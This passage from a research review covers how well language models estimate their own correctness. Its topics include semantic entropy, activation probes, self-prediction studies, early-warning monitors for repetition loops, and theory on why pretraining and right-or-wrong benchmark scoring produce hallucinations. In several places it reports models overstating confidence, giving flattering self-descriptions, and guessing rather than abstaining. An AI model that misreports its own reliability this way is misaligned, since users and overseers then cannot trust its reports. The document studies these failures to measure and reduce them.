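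More samples can make calibration worse. When GPT-5-mini stated one answer and its probability on CoQA, a set of conversational questions, it was right 95.6% of the time and had an ECE of only 0.010. With five samples, the ECE rose to 0.108. Wang and Zhang suggest that a few stray answers lowered the combined confidence on questions the model nearly always got right.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic entropy measures how much a model's sampled answers vary in meaning. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) designed it in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that another random sample could have given a different answer. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes names the right mutation of a protein and sometimes a neighbouring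 one.

The method first samples about ten answers. It then puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other in the context of the question. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" belong together when the question asks for the capital of France. Finally, it computes the entropy of the groups, where $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$:

$$\text{SE} = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

If token probabilities are available, we can estimate $p_c$ by adding up the probabilities of the answers in the group. If they aren't, we can use the share of samples that fall in the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version performed about as well.

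Suppose ten samples fall into groups of 7, 2 and 1. The shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

$$\text{SE} = -(0.7\ln 0.7 + 0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.1\ln 0.1) \approx 0.250 + 0.322 + 0.230 = 0.80$$

Semantic entropy ranges from 0, when all ten answers mean the same thing, to $\ln 10$, or 2.30, when all ten differ in meaning. If the ten answers were all worded differently, an entropy computed from the exact text would be 2.30, even though seven of them agree. Semantic entropy also depends on how the answers outside the majority are split, which the majority's share doesn't measure. Groups of 7, 1, 1 and 1 have the same agreement of 0.7, but their entropy is 0.94 because the other three answers also differ from one another.

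An entropy of 0.80 can be converted into a probability of error only by comparing entropies with results on marked examples. Grouping the answers also takes computation, because each new answer must be checked against one member of each existing group until one matches. In this example that takes between 11 and 23 comparisons, depending on the order of the samples, and each comparison runs in both directions.

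Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six open models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Its average AUROC for spotting wrong answers was 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy without grouping by meaning and 0.698 for the probability the model gave to "true" when asked whether its answer was true. Wang and Zhang tested newer models, using five samples instead of ten. Semantic entropy averaged 0.761 in their tests, slightly behind the best sampling methods.

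Grouping can also go wrong. When one model gave the launch date of a television service as "1998" in some samples and "1 October 1998" in others, the program treated these as different answers and raised a false alarm.

### When the model repeats the same mistake

Now let the model give the same false answer ten times. There is one group, with a share of 1, so the semantic entropy is

$$\text{SE} = -(1 \times \ln 1) = 0$$

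If a model gives the same false answer in all ten samples, it gets the same score as a perfectly certain answer. The score measures only whether the samples agree, so no threshold can separate this case from ten correct answers. Taking more samples hardly helps. A model that produces a particular false answer with probability 0.98 will give it in all ten samples in about 82% of tests.

Farquhar and colleagues say their method cannot detect such errors, which include common misconceptions learned from training data and systematic mistakes in reasoning. Semantic entropy still did well in their experiments, which suggests that a large share of the errors made by models of that period were arbitrary. This may not be true of newer models. GPT-6.2 Astra's errors on *Humanity's First Exam* clustered in a few families of prompts. If the individual prompts behind these errors failed on nearly every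 attempt, repeated sampling would miss most of the errors.

Catching an error that a model repeats requires evidence from outside that model, such as a trusted document or a different model's answer. Wang and Zhang describe work by Xue and colleagues that compared a model's answer with a second model's and found that even a weaker second model added useful information. However, two models can make the same error, particularly if they were trained on similar text.

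### Classifiers trained on activations

As a model processes each token, its layers compute long lists of numbers known as activations. A developer can collect these for answers already marked right or wrong and train a classifier, often called a probe, to tell the two apart. The usual choice is logistic regression:

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations at one chosen point, such as the token just after the answer. Training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. Using the classifier takes one run of the model and a little arithmetic, but only the developer or someone else with the model's weights can do it.

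Because its training labels are based on the correct answers, such a classifier can in principle learn to recognise errors that the model repeats every time. In practice, the results have been modest. The classifier that Farquhar and colleagues trained had an average AUROC of 0.687, well below that of semantic entropy, and it did even worse when trained on questions from a different dataset.

Kumaran's experiment suggests one reason. On trivia questions, a classifier applied to Gemma 4 31B's activations just after the answer predicted correctness with an AUROC of about 0.66, no better than combining stated confidence with token probability. A second classifier, applied to activations from the same point, predicted whether the model would later stand by its answer or abstain with an AUROC of about 0.94. The activations were thus much more informative about what the model would do than about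 whether it was right. Both classifiers were simple, and more complex ones might find more, but no classifier can recover knowledge the model doesn't have.

### Early commitment and persistent uncertainty

Thoria and colleagues looked for a way to tell which errors a given signal will catch. They distinguish committed failures, in which the model settles on a wrong approach early and continues with little sign of doubt, from persistent failures, in which it remains uncertain to the end. When every sample gives the same wrong answer, a committed failure is the more likely cause.

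The researchers had models reason step by step through problems in mathematics, science and programming. They measured the model's uncertainty at each token by the spread of the token probabilities and the gap between the top two. They then trained a classifier to predict failure from either the first 128 to 2,048 tokens or the whole text. The early tokens should predict best if failures are committed, because later tokens would only weaken the signal, while the whole text should predict best if failures are persistent.

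Of 23 configurations, most of which paired one model with one benchmark, 14 were committed and 9 were persistent. The prediction held in all 14 committed configurations and in 6 of the 9 persistent ones. The remaining three were too close to call.

This count is weaker evidence than it seems, because a configuration qualified as committed only if some early part of the text had scored higher than the whole text. The prediction was therefore almost certain to hold for committed configurations. The benefit, measured in PR-AUC, was also small. PR-AUC measures how well a classifier finds failures without raising false alarms, and random guessing gives a score equal to the failure rate. Stopping at the best early point improved PR-AUC by an average of 0.013 in the committed configurations, and in most of them the difference could have been due to chance.

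The comparison with repeated sampling is more useful for choosing a signal. On 198 graduate-level science questions, agreement among 15 samples reached a PR-AUC of about 0.78, while token uncertainty from a single sample reached about 0.42. The results were roughly the same for all three models tested, including Gemma 4 31B, whose failures were of the committed kind. Adding token uncertainty to agreement raised the score by 0.026 to 0.045, but these gains are uncertain because there were so few failures.

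So repeated sampling is still useful despite committed failure, but it should be supplemented. The first sample can also identify questions that don't need the other 14. With Gemma, Thoria and colleagues could skip repeated sampling on the 30% of questions where the first sample looked most certain and still flag all 20 questions that majority voting got wrong. With Qwen3.5-9B, whose failures were persistent, they could safely skip it on 20%.

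The method labels a whole configuration as committed or persistent, and it needs answers already marked correct or incorrect to do so. For one new answer, ten identical samples could mean either a correct solution or a committed failure, and the label isn't enough to tell which.

### What longer reasoning changes

A model's stated confidence is usually better calibrated when the model reasons for longer. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than non-reasoning models, and that their calibration improved as they reasoned. Non-reasoning models also became better calibrated when the prompt included three examples of slow, exploratory reasoning to imitate, so the improvement seems to come from the reasoning itself and not only from special training.

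The gain has limits. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) ran GPT-5 at three levels of reasoning effort. The model's Brier score fell from 0.141 at the low setting to 0.117 at the standard one, then rose slightly to 0.121 at the high one. Brier scores also improve when a model gets more answers right, so part of the initial drop may come from higher accuracy. Size mattered more than recency in this test. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.103, while the small Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, from the same generation, scored 0.367, which is worse than the 0.25 a model would get by always answering "50%".

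On some tasks, reasoning can make a model's confidence less accurate. Kale asked two models for their confidence before and after they answered each question. On logic puzzles, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 to 0.472 and its AUROC fell from 0.767 to 0.695, but GPT-5.4's ECE fell from 0.483 to 0.286. Kale limited answers to 450 tokens, which is short for a hard puzzle, so the result may not apply to models that reason at length.

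*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) argues that, for some models and kinds of problem, reasoning past a certain point causes overconfidence, because a model that starts from a wrong idea keeps finding support for it. This mechanism resembles committed failure, but the evidence for it is thin. The paper used 47 trick questions and varied the amount of reasoning only on a small Llama model. That model was better calibrated with heavy reasoning (ECE 0.015) than with light reasoning (ECE 0.104).

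Reasoning may also change how useful repeated sampling is. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that one long chain of reasoning may already reveal uncertainty that would otherwise appear only across several samples. We therefore can't use results from ordinary models to determine how many samples a reasoning model needs.

### Other languages and unfamiliar questions

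Translation alone does little harm to the calibration of strong models' stated confidence. Kale translated trivia, mathematics and logic questions into Marathi. When the models rated their confidence in finished answers, the change in expected calibration error ranged from −0.016 to +0.045.

Questions about local matters were much harder for the models to judge. Native speakers wrote 201 questions about events reported in the Marathi press, and Kale compared the results with those on English trivia.

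| Model | ECE, English trivia | ECE, local Marathi | AUROC, English trivia | AUROC, local Marathi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.194 | 0.287 | 0.606 | 0.579 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.077 | 0.255 | 0.703 | 0.616 |

Claude's confidence lost more discrimination than GPT-5.4's, which already separated right answers from wrong ones poorly on the English questions and so had less room to drop. Locality may not explain the whole gap, because the local questions also differed from the trivia in other ways and human graders could give them partial credit.

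Confidence estimated by sampling can still be poorly calibrated on unfamiliar questions. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* measured confidence by averaging the stated scores of the samples that agreed with the majority answer. Before any training to improve calibration, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.176 on familiar kinds of questions and 0.305 on out-of-distribution questions. A confidence threshold chosen on familiar questions would therefore let through more errors than expected on new ones.

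## Whether a model can tell beforehand that it will fail

Repeated sampling and most uses of stated confidence assess an answer after the model has produced it. A warning before the model starts would be more useful because it could prevent a wasted attempt. When the attempt is an action, such as sending a payment or changing a database, it may be the only warning that comes in time.

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) ran the experiments that much later work follows. They measured two probabilities, called P(True) and P(IK), in Anthropic models of 0.8 to 52 billion parameters, most of them trained only to predict text.

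### P(True) and P(IK)

P(True) is the probability a model gives, after answering, that one particular answer is right. A program shows the model a question and an answer the model wrote, asks whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false, and reads the probability of the token for (A). With no examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding 20 worked examples improved its calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers to the same question also helped, mainly on questions with short answers.

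P(IK), short for "probability that I know", concerns the question alone. It is the chance that the model will answer correctly if it tries. To train a predictor of it, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question at temperature 1. If 20 were right, they put 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" into the training set and 10 copies labelled "I don't know". They then added a small extra output to the model, which gives a probability $p$ at the last token of the question, and trained the whole model to reduce the loss

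$$L = -\left[\frac{k}{30}\ln p + \left(1-\frac{k}{30}\right)\ln(1-p)\right]$$

where $k$ is the number of right answers. The loss is lowest when $p = k/30$, so the model learns to predict its success rate on the question and not the result of a single try.

On new trivia questions, the largest model's P(IK) was well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864. P(IK) also changed with other text in the prompt. It was 18% for a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. It rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came before the question, although the training questions had come without articles. Hints for mathematics problems also raised P(IK), but hints that led to a wrong answer partly misled the predictor.

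P(IK) transferred less well to other kinds of task. The researchers compared a predictor trained only on trivia with one trained on the first four tasks in this table.

| Test task | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier, trivia only | Brier, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| Completing a story (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
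| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia predictor ranked the questions nearly correctly but gave them the wrong probabilities, which could be corrected by rescaling with a few marked examples. On story completion, it gave low probabilities to almost everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 was worse than always predicting 50%. Rescaling would help much less there, because the ranking was barely informative.

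### Predicting success and acting on the prediction

One can ask a model whether it will succeed without having access to its internals. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) tested this on 1,140 Python tasks. Each model estimated its chance of solving a task in one attempt, and attempted the task in a separate run. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most did better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. More capable Llama and GPT models were no better at this than weaker ones. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at making the distinction, although most of them still scored lower on it (measured by AUROC) than several Llama and GPT models.

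The researchers switched off hidden reasoning in this experiment, because a reasoning model could have used it to solve the task before predicting whether it would succeed. The results therefore don't show how well a reasoning model predicts its success when it can reason first.

In a second experiment, a wrong prediction cost money. The researchers offered each model nine coding contracts in a row, paying $1 for a correct program and charging $1 for an incorrect one. The model could decline any contract, and it saw how its earlier ones had turned out. Half the tasks were within its ability. If it accepts a share $a$ of the tasks it can solve and a share $b$ of those it can't, its expected profit per contract in dollars is

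$$\tfrac{1}{2}a - \tfrac{1}{2}b$$

A model with perfect judgement earns 50 cents per contract, while one that accepts or declines everything earns nothing. A model that accepts 70% of the solvable tasks and 30% of the others earns 20 cents.

GPT-4.1 barely changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half, and its profit rose even though its AUROC did not. A model that accepts nearly every contract doesn't use its ability to tell good contracts from bad ones. When it becomes more selective, it turns down a larger share of the bad contracts than of the good ones. The models' decisions were also roughly rational given their own estimates, since each model quite consistently accepted contracts above some level of confidence, but they lost money because those estimates were too high.

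Barkan and colleagues built the contracts from 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. This gave all the models equal odds, but it also meant that a model could have earned the maximum by predicting which tasks are hard for language models in general, without any information about its own abilities.

In the third experiment, ten models attempted 499 repairs to real software, with up to 70 tool calls for each. After every call, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. For only four of the ten models did the estimate made after submission distinguish successes from failures significantly better than the first one, although the researchers had expected estimates to improve as the work went on. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. They quickly gained confidence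 on the repairs they would complete, which raised their AUROC, and then slowly gained confidence on the ones they would fail, which lowered it. Reasoning models did no better than the others. The newest models in the study were GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may behave differently.

### What activations reveal before the first token

A model's activations may contain information about its chances that its stated confidence leaves out. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, looked for it in six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. They recorded each model's activations $h$ at the last token of a question, before it had produced any of the answer. They then averaged the activations separately for the questions the model got right and those it got wrong, and took the direction from one average to the other:

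$$w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}, \qquad \text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)\cdot w}{\lVert w\rVert}$$

Here $\mu$ is the midpoint between the two averages, so a positive score means the activations are closer to the average for questions the model gets right. The researchers found the direction using trivia questions, and as few as 160 were enough for a robust probe.

They compared the probe with an assessor that saw only a numerical representation of the question's text and with the confidence each model stated in advance. The AUROC values, averaged over the six models, were as follows.

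| Test questions | Text-only assessor | Stated confidence | Activation probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.81 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Which country a city is in | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| Simple sums | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.83 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.56 |

The text-only assessor did best on trivia, which both it and the probe were trained on, but the probe did much better on other factual questions. There were some exceptions to these averages. For example, Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence beat the probe on simple sums, by 0.913 to 0.835.

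Nothing worked well on the school mathematics problems except a probe trained on them, which did reasonably well. The activations therefore contain some relevant information, but in a different direction from the one that works for trivia. Predicting failure on a new kind of task may require labeled examples of that task.

In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) used activations from the same moment to predict what a model would do. Their main model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote out its reasoning before answering. They trained a classifier to predict the outcome and accepted its predictions only when its confidence passed a threshold. They set the threshold on held-out examples so that about 90% of accepted predictions would be right.

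The classifier was very good at predicting refusals. It made a prediction on 83% of a mixture of malicious and harmless requests, and on 44% and 15% of two sets of questions that included unanswerable ones. Over 90% of these predictions were correct. Formatting errors were harder to predict. When the model had to answer in JSON, a structured data format, the classifier made predictions on just over 8% of inputs in two datasets and on none in a third. Classifiers were close to chance at predicting whether the model would choose a wrong option in a multiple-choice test.

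Ashok and May suggest that a classifier can't detect an error if recognising it takes knowledge the model lacks. That fits Kumaran's finding that activations are much better at predicting whether a model will stand by an answer than whether the answer is right. But their suggestion doesn't explain why Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues could predict errors on factual questions. The type of question may explain the difference. When a model has to recall a birth year, it often fails because it never learned the date, and its activations may reflect that before it answers. In a multiple-choice test, it may go wrong later, during the reasoning.

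### Familiar names and confident inventions

A probe might detect whether the model recognises the name in a question. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) looked for such a signal with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few features from a large learned set. Some features indicated that the model recognised an athlete or a film, and others indicated that it didn't.

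The researchers then changed these features artificially and could make the model refuse questions about entities it knew, or invent details about unknown entities when it would otherwise have declined to answer. The features appear to act on the parts of the model that normally carry facts about an entity to the end of the question. The researchers had found the features in a model without chat training, but the same features also controlled refusals in the chat version, so chat training seems to have reused an existing mechanism.

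A model can recognise a name without knowing a particular fact about the person. Suppose a scientist's name is common in the training text but their place of birth is not. If the name triggers the "known" feature, the model may make up a plausible town instead of declining to answer. The steering experiment shows that these features can cause such made-up answers, but not how often they do so without steering.

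A probe that relied on the same feature would miss such an error, because the feature that led the model to answer would also raise the probe's score. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues give an example that fits this pattern. Mistral 7B gave A. A. Milne's birth year as 1892 instead of 1882, one of the wrong answers with the highest probe scores. Scores were usually very low when models replied "I don't know".

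### Privileged access, general difficulty or surface cues

A model could predict its own success well for three reasons. It may have privileged access, using information about its own state that an outside predictor with the same evidence would lack. It may use information about what is generally hard for language models, which another model could also use. Or it may rely on surface cues, such as a topic or phrasing that happens to correlate with errors in one dataset.

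How a model predicts its own failures affects how useful its warnings are. If it relies on surface cues, its predictions stop working when the questions change. If it relies on general knowledge of difficulty, its predictions carry over to new questions but miss weaknesses peculiar to that model. The model would be a better source of warnings than a separate predictor only if it had privileged access to information about itself.

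One can test for surface cues by changing the kind of question and by comparing the model with a predictor that sees only the text. The probe's results on cities and simple sums are hard to explain by surface cues alone, but they could still reflect general difficulty, because any model's activations might show whether a city is famous. Separating general difficulty from privileged access requires a second model that tries to predict the first model's failures.

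Kadavath and colleagues tried this with two 12-billion-parameter models, A and B, which had the same design but different training text. They looked at trivia questions that only one of the two had answered correctly.

| Model that answered correctly | Number of questions | Mean P(IK) given by A | Mean P(IK) given by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | 650 | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| Only B | 826 | 0.408 | 0.477 |

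Each model gave higher P(IK) scores to the questions it got right itself. If P(IK) measured only general difficulty, both models would have rated the same group of questions as easier, so P(IK) contains some information specific to the model. However, the difference in scores is only about 6 percentage points.

The researchers then trained each model to predict the other's successes. A predictor built from B predicted B's successes better than one built from A, with an AUROC of 0.872 compared with 0.846. Both predictors had an AUROC of 0.863 on A's successes, so only B had an advantage in predicting itself.

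*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) found a larger advantage when models predicted simple properties of their own output, such as the second character of an answer or whether a numerical answer would be even, without first writing the answer. The researchers trained one model on examples of its own behaviour and another on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, then tested both on new tasks.

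| Model being predicted | Accuracy predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o was the more capable model, yet it predicted Llama's behaviour much less accurately than Llama did, and more training examples did not close the gap. The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on answers from a Claude model. Its predictions then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, although it had not been trained to predict the new behaviour.

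Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may predict a property of its answer by internally computing the start of the answer and then determining the property from that. This would explain why models failed to predict features of long outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. Llama also lost its advantage in predicting its own behavior when asked whether it would change its answer after being asked "Are you sure?" Llama predicted this correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 76.5% of the time.

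*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that models showed strong signs of introspection only after special training, and that the comparison did not control for how similar the two models were. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, which could help it predict its own output even without privileged access.

Even if the privileged access is real, it may not help much in predicting failures. Binder and colleagues point out that whether an answer is true depends on facts the model can't inspect directly. By computing its answer in advance, a model could detect that it might give either of two answers but, as with repeated sampling, it would not detect that an answer it gives every time is false.

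### Self-descriptions that fit any model

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on nine evaluations. Most measured behaviour, such as how often a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects, and one measured accuracy. Each evaluation covered several conditions, such as different school subjects. The models predicted their own rate of the behaviour, or their accuracy, in each condition, and the researchers correlated these predictions with the measured rates. A correlation of 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

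| Basis of the prediction | All nine evaluations | Accuracy only |
|---|---|---|
| A description, asked about itself | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| A description, asked about AI in general | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| The exact questions, asked about itself | 0.24 | 0.43 |
| The exact questions, asked about AI in general | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| The exact questions, average of other models' answers about themselves | 0.35 | 0.62 |
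| Other models' measured results | 0.53 | 0.83 |

The model predicted better when it saw the exact questions, but asking it about itself worked no better than asking it about AI in general. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its performance better still, perhaps partly because averaging several predictions removes noise. Other models' scores would be a better guide to which subjects a model will be weak in than its own predictions.

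The accuracy results are weak evidence about privileged access, because only about 4% of the predictable variation in accuracy was specific to one model. Largely the same subjects were hard for all the models, so privileged access could add little to a model's predictions of its own accuracy. Subject averages could also hide an ability to predict accuracy on individual questions. The behavioural tests are stronger evidence because the models differed much more on several of them.

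Self-descriptions were also flattering. On the evaluations where a high rate was harmful, models that had seen only a description estimated their own rate as 0.15 lower than that of AI agents in general, on a scale from 0 to 1. They also predicted higher accuracy for themselves. Frontier models' self-descriptions were not detectably more accurate than those of smaller models, though the margin of error was wide. Training a model on its own record brought only narrow gains and changed the behaviour it was learning to predict.

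### Detecting a failure and warning of it

A monitor that reads activations while the model writes can have a nearly perfect AUROC and still raise its alarm too late. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studied repetition loops, in which a model repeats itself until it reaches its length limit. A loop has a definite first token, so the researchers could check whether an alarm came before it. They used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and sampled ten responses of up to 4,096 tokens to each of 3,630 prompts.

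The monitor scores every token, but the usual AUROC uses only the highest score in each response. An alarm in the middle of a loop therefore counts as much as one well before it. Every looping response runs to the length limit, so even a rule that flags only the token at that limit gets an AUROC of about 0.999. This rule can never warn of a loop, because it raises an alarm only after the loop has used up the remaining tokens.

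De Negri and colleagues instead set each monitor's threshold so that about 5% of healthy responses would trigger an alarm. They then counted how often the first alarm on a looping response came before the loop.

| Monitor | AUROC | First alarm before the loop | Median time of first alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length rule, Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 0% | 3,276 tokens after |
| Activation probe, Apertus 8B | 0.999 | 66% | 172 tokens before |
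| Activation probe, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.999 | 59% | 137 tokens before |
| Activation probe, Mistral 7B | 0.992 | 26% | 108 tokens after |

Random alarms would have come before the loop in 17% to 34% of cases, so the probes for Apertus and Llama did better than chance. On prompts from sources not used in training, the rate fell to 20% for Llama's probe and 12% for Mistral's. Both probes still raised an alarm on almost every loop, but usually after it had begun.

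Because loops are rare, false alarms can also outnumber true ones. If 3 responses in 100 loop and 5% of the others trigger an alarm, there will be about 5 false alarms for every 3 true ones, and on Apertus about 2 of those 3 would come in time. Stopping the model at every alarm would interrupt more good responses than bad ones. That may be acceptable if a failure would do serious harm and restarting takes little time or compute.

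For other failures, it is harder to measure whether a warning came in time. A software agent may misread its instructions at the second step and break something at the fortieth. Anyone testing a monitor on such runs would have to decide which step counts as the start of the failure, and the measured warning time would depend on that choice.

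## Why training makes models overconfident, and how to train for calibration

Language models tend to overstate their confidence, partly because of how developers train and test them. A model first learns to predict the text of a very large collection of documents (pretraining), then learns to answer questions and carry out tasks (post-training). Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that pretraining makes some errors unavoidable, and that the usual way of scoring tests then rewards guessing. *Nature* published a revised version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, in April 2026.

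"Why Language Models Hallucinate" defines a hallucination as a plausible falsehood stated with confidence. In one of its examples, DeepSeek-V3, an open model, was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

### Generating statements and judging them

The argument links two tasks: generating true statements and judging whether a given statement is true. Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of valid plausible statements and $\mathcal{E}$ the set of false ones. Kalai and colleagues imagine a test in which half the statements come from the training text, which they assume contains no errors, and half are random picks from $\mathcal{E}$. A pretrained model gives every statement a probability, so anyone can use it to take this test. The rule is to call a statement valid if the model gives it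 a probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$. If $\text{err}_{\text{test}}$ is the share of the test that this rule gets wrong, and $\text{err}$ is the chance that a statement the model generates is false, then

$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{test}} - \frac{|\mathcal{V}|}{|\mathcal{E}|} - \delta$$

Here $\delta$ measures miscalibration as the gap between the total probability the model assigns to statements above the threshold and their total probability in the training text.

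The factor of 2 follows from the two kinds of mistake the rule can make on the test. If the rule accepts a false statement, the model generates that statement with probability above $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, which is at least twice its weight in the test. If the rule rejects valid statements, some of the training text lies below the threshold, and a model with a small $\delta$ must put about as much probability on statements below the threshold. Each valid statement there has probability at most $1/|\mathcal{E}|$, so valid statements account for at most $|\mathcal{V}|/|\mathcal{E}|$ of that probability and the rest falls on false statements.

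When the model answers questions, the ratio is the number of valid answers to each question divided by the number of false ones. A birthday question has 364 false answers and two valid ones, the right date and "I don't know", so the ratio is about 0.005. If the rule misjudges 10% of the test and $\delta$ is 0.02, at least 17% of the model's answers will be false.

The bound is useful only if false answers far outnumber valid ones and $\delta$ is small. For true-or-false questions, the ratio of valid to false answers is at least 1, which makes the bound uninformative, though a separate theorem covers multiple choice. Kalai and colleagues expect $\delta$ to be small after pretraining, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its training loss just by scaling some of its probabilities up or down. Errors in real training text would add to the model's error rate.

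The theorem doesn't make hallucination inevitable. A program that looks up answers in a fixed database and otherwise replies "I don't know" never hallucinates. The bound allows this because the program's output does not resemble the training text, which makes $\delta$ large. "Calibration" in this theorem describes how often a model generates each statement, so a finished model can depart from the training text in this way and still state well-calibrated confidence in its answers.

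### Facts that appear only once

Spelling and grammar follow patterns that a model can learn, but nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. For arbitrary facts like these, Kalai and colleagues base a second bound on the singleton rate $\text{sr}$, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training examples divided by the number of examples, $N$. If every question has at least $K$ false answers, then with a probability of at least 99%,

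$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{K} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

The bound builds on Alan Turing's estimator, which uses the share of observations seen exactly once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training examples appear exactly once, about 20% of further birthday questions from the same source will concern birthdays the model never saw, and a model that imitates its training text will often give a date anyway.

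Kalai and colleagues summarise this by saying that such a model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts, but that figure holds only for very large training sets. If the model has no miscalibration, the formula's lower bound on the error rate is just under 8% with a million training examples and 18% with 100 million.

Rarely mentioned facts are a candidate failure region, but models can also get frequently mentioned facts wrong. For example, models have often invented references, even though other documents usually cite a published book or article several times. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store such details less reliably than a database would. Some errors have nothing to do with how rare a fact is. When asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, probably in part because it processes tokens rather than letters. DeepSeek's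 reasoning model R1 spelled out the word and correctly counted one.

Kalai and Vempala published an earlier version of this theorem in 2024, with a weaker notion of truth. As *Innovation* (2026) points out, a model trained on Wikipedia would count as hallucinating whenever it produced a statement absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer version separates valid statements from false ones, but to do so it assumes that the training text contains no errors.

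### What post-training does to confidence

The best-known evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of graphs OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. On multiple-choice questions, the probabilities the pretrained model gave to the options closely matched how often those options were right. The match was much poorer after reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, receives a score called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce answers that score well.

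Rewarding a model only for right answers can distort its probabilities. Suppose a calibrated model gives option A a probability of 0.6 and option B 0.4. If it samples its answers from these probabilities, it is right $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$ of the time. If it always chose A, it would be right 60% of the time. A reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one therefore pushes the probability of A towards 1, although A is still right only 60% of the time.

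The same kind of reward can inflate stated confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used it to train the small model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA's multi-paragraph questions. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but the AUROC of the model's stated confidence fell from 0.54 to 0.50. After training, its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, which a model with 63% accuracy would get by always claiming to be 100% sure. The ECE had been 0.53 before training, but it fell because more answers were right, not because the model had become more cautious. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

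Training on human preferences may add to models' overconfidence. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) describes an argument by DeVilling that this training rewards fluent assertions whether or not the model has grounds for them.

Developers have still made progress. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) states that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than earlier models, especially when reasoning. But the effect of reasoning is disputed. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) cites several studies in which longer reasoning increased hallucinations and made models worse at abstaining.

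### Why right-or-wrong marking rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ points on average, so even a wild guess scores higher on average than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstention. The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale on which "I don't know" may earn 3 or 4 points, while a fair answer containing hallucinations may earn 5 or 6.

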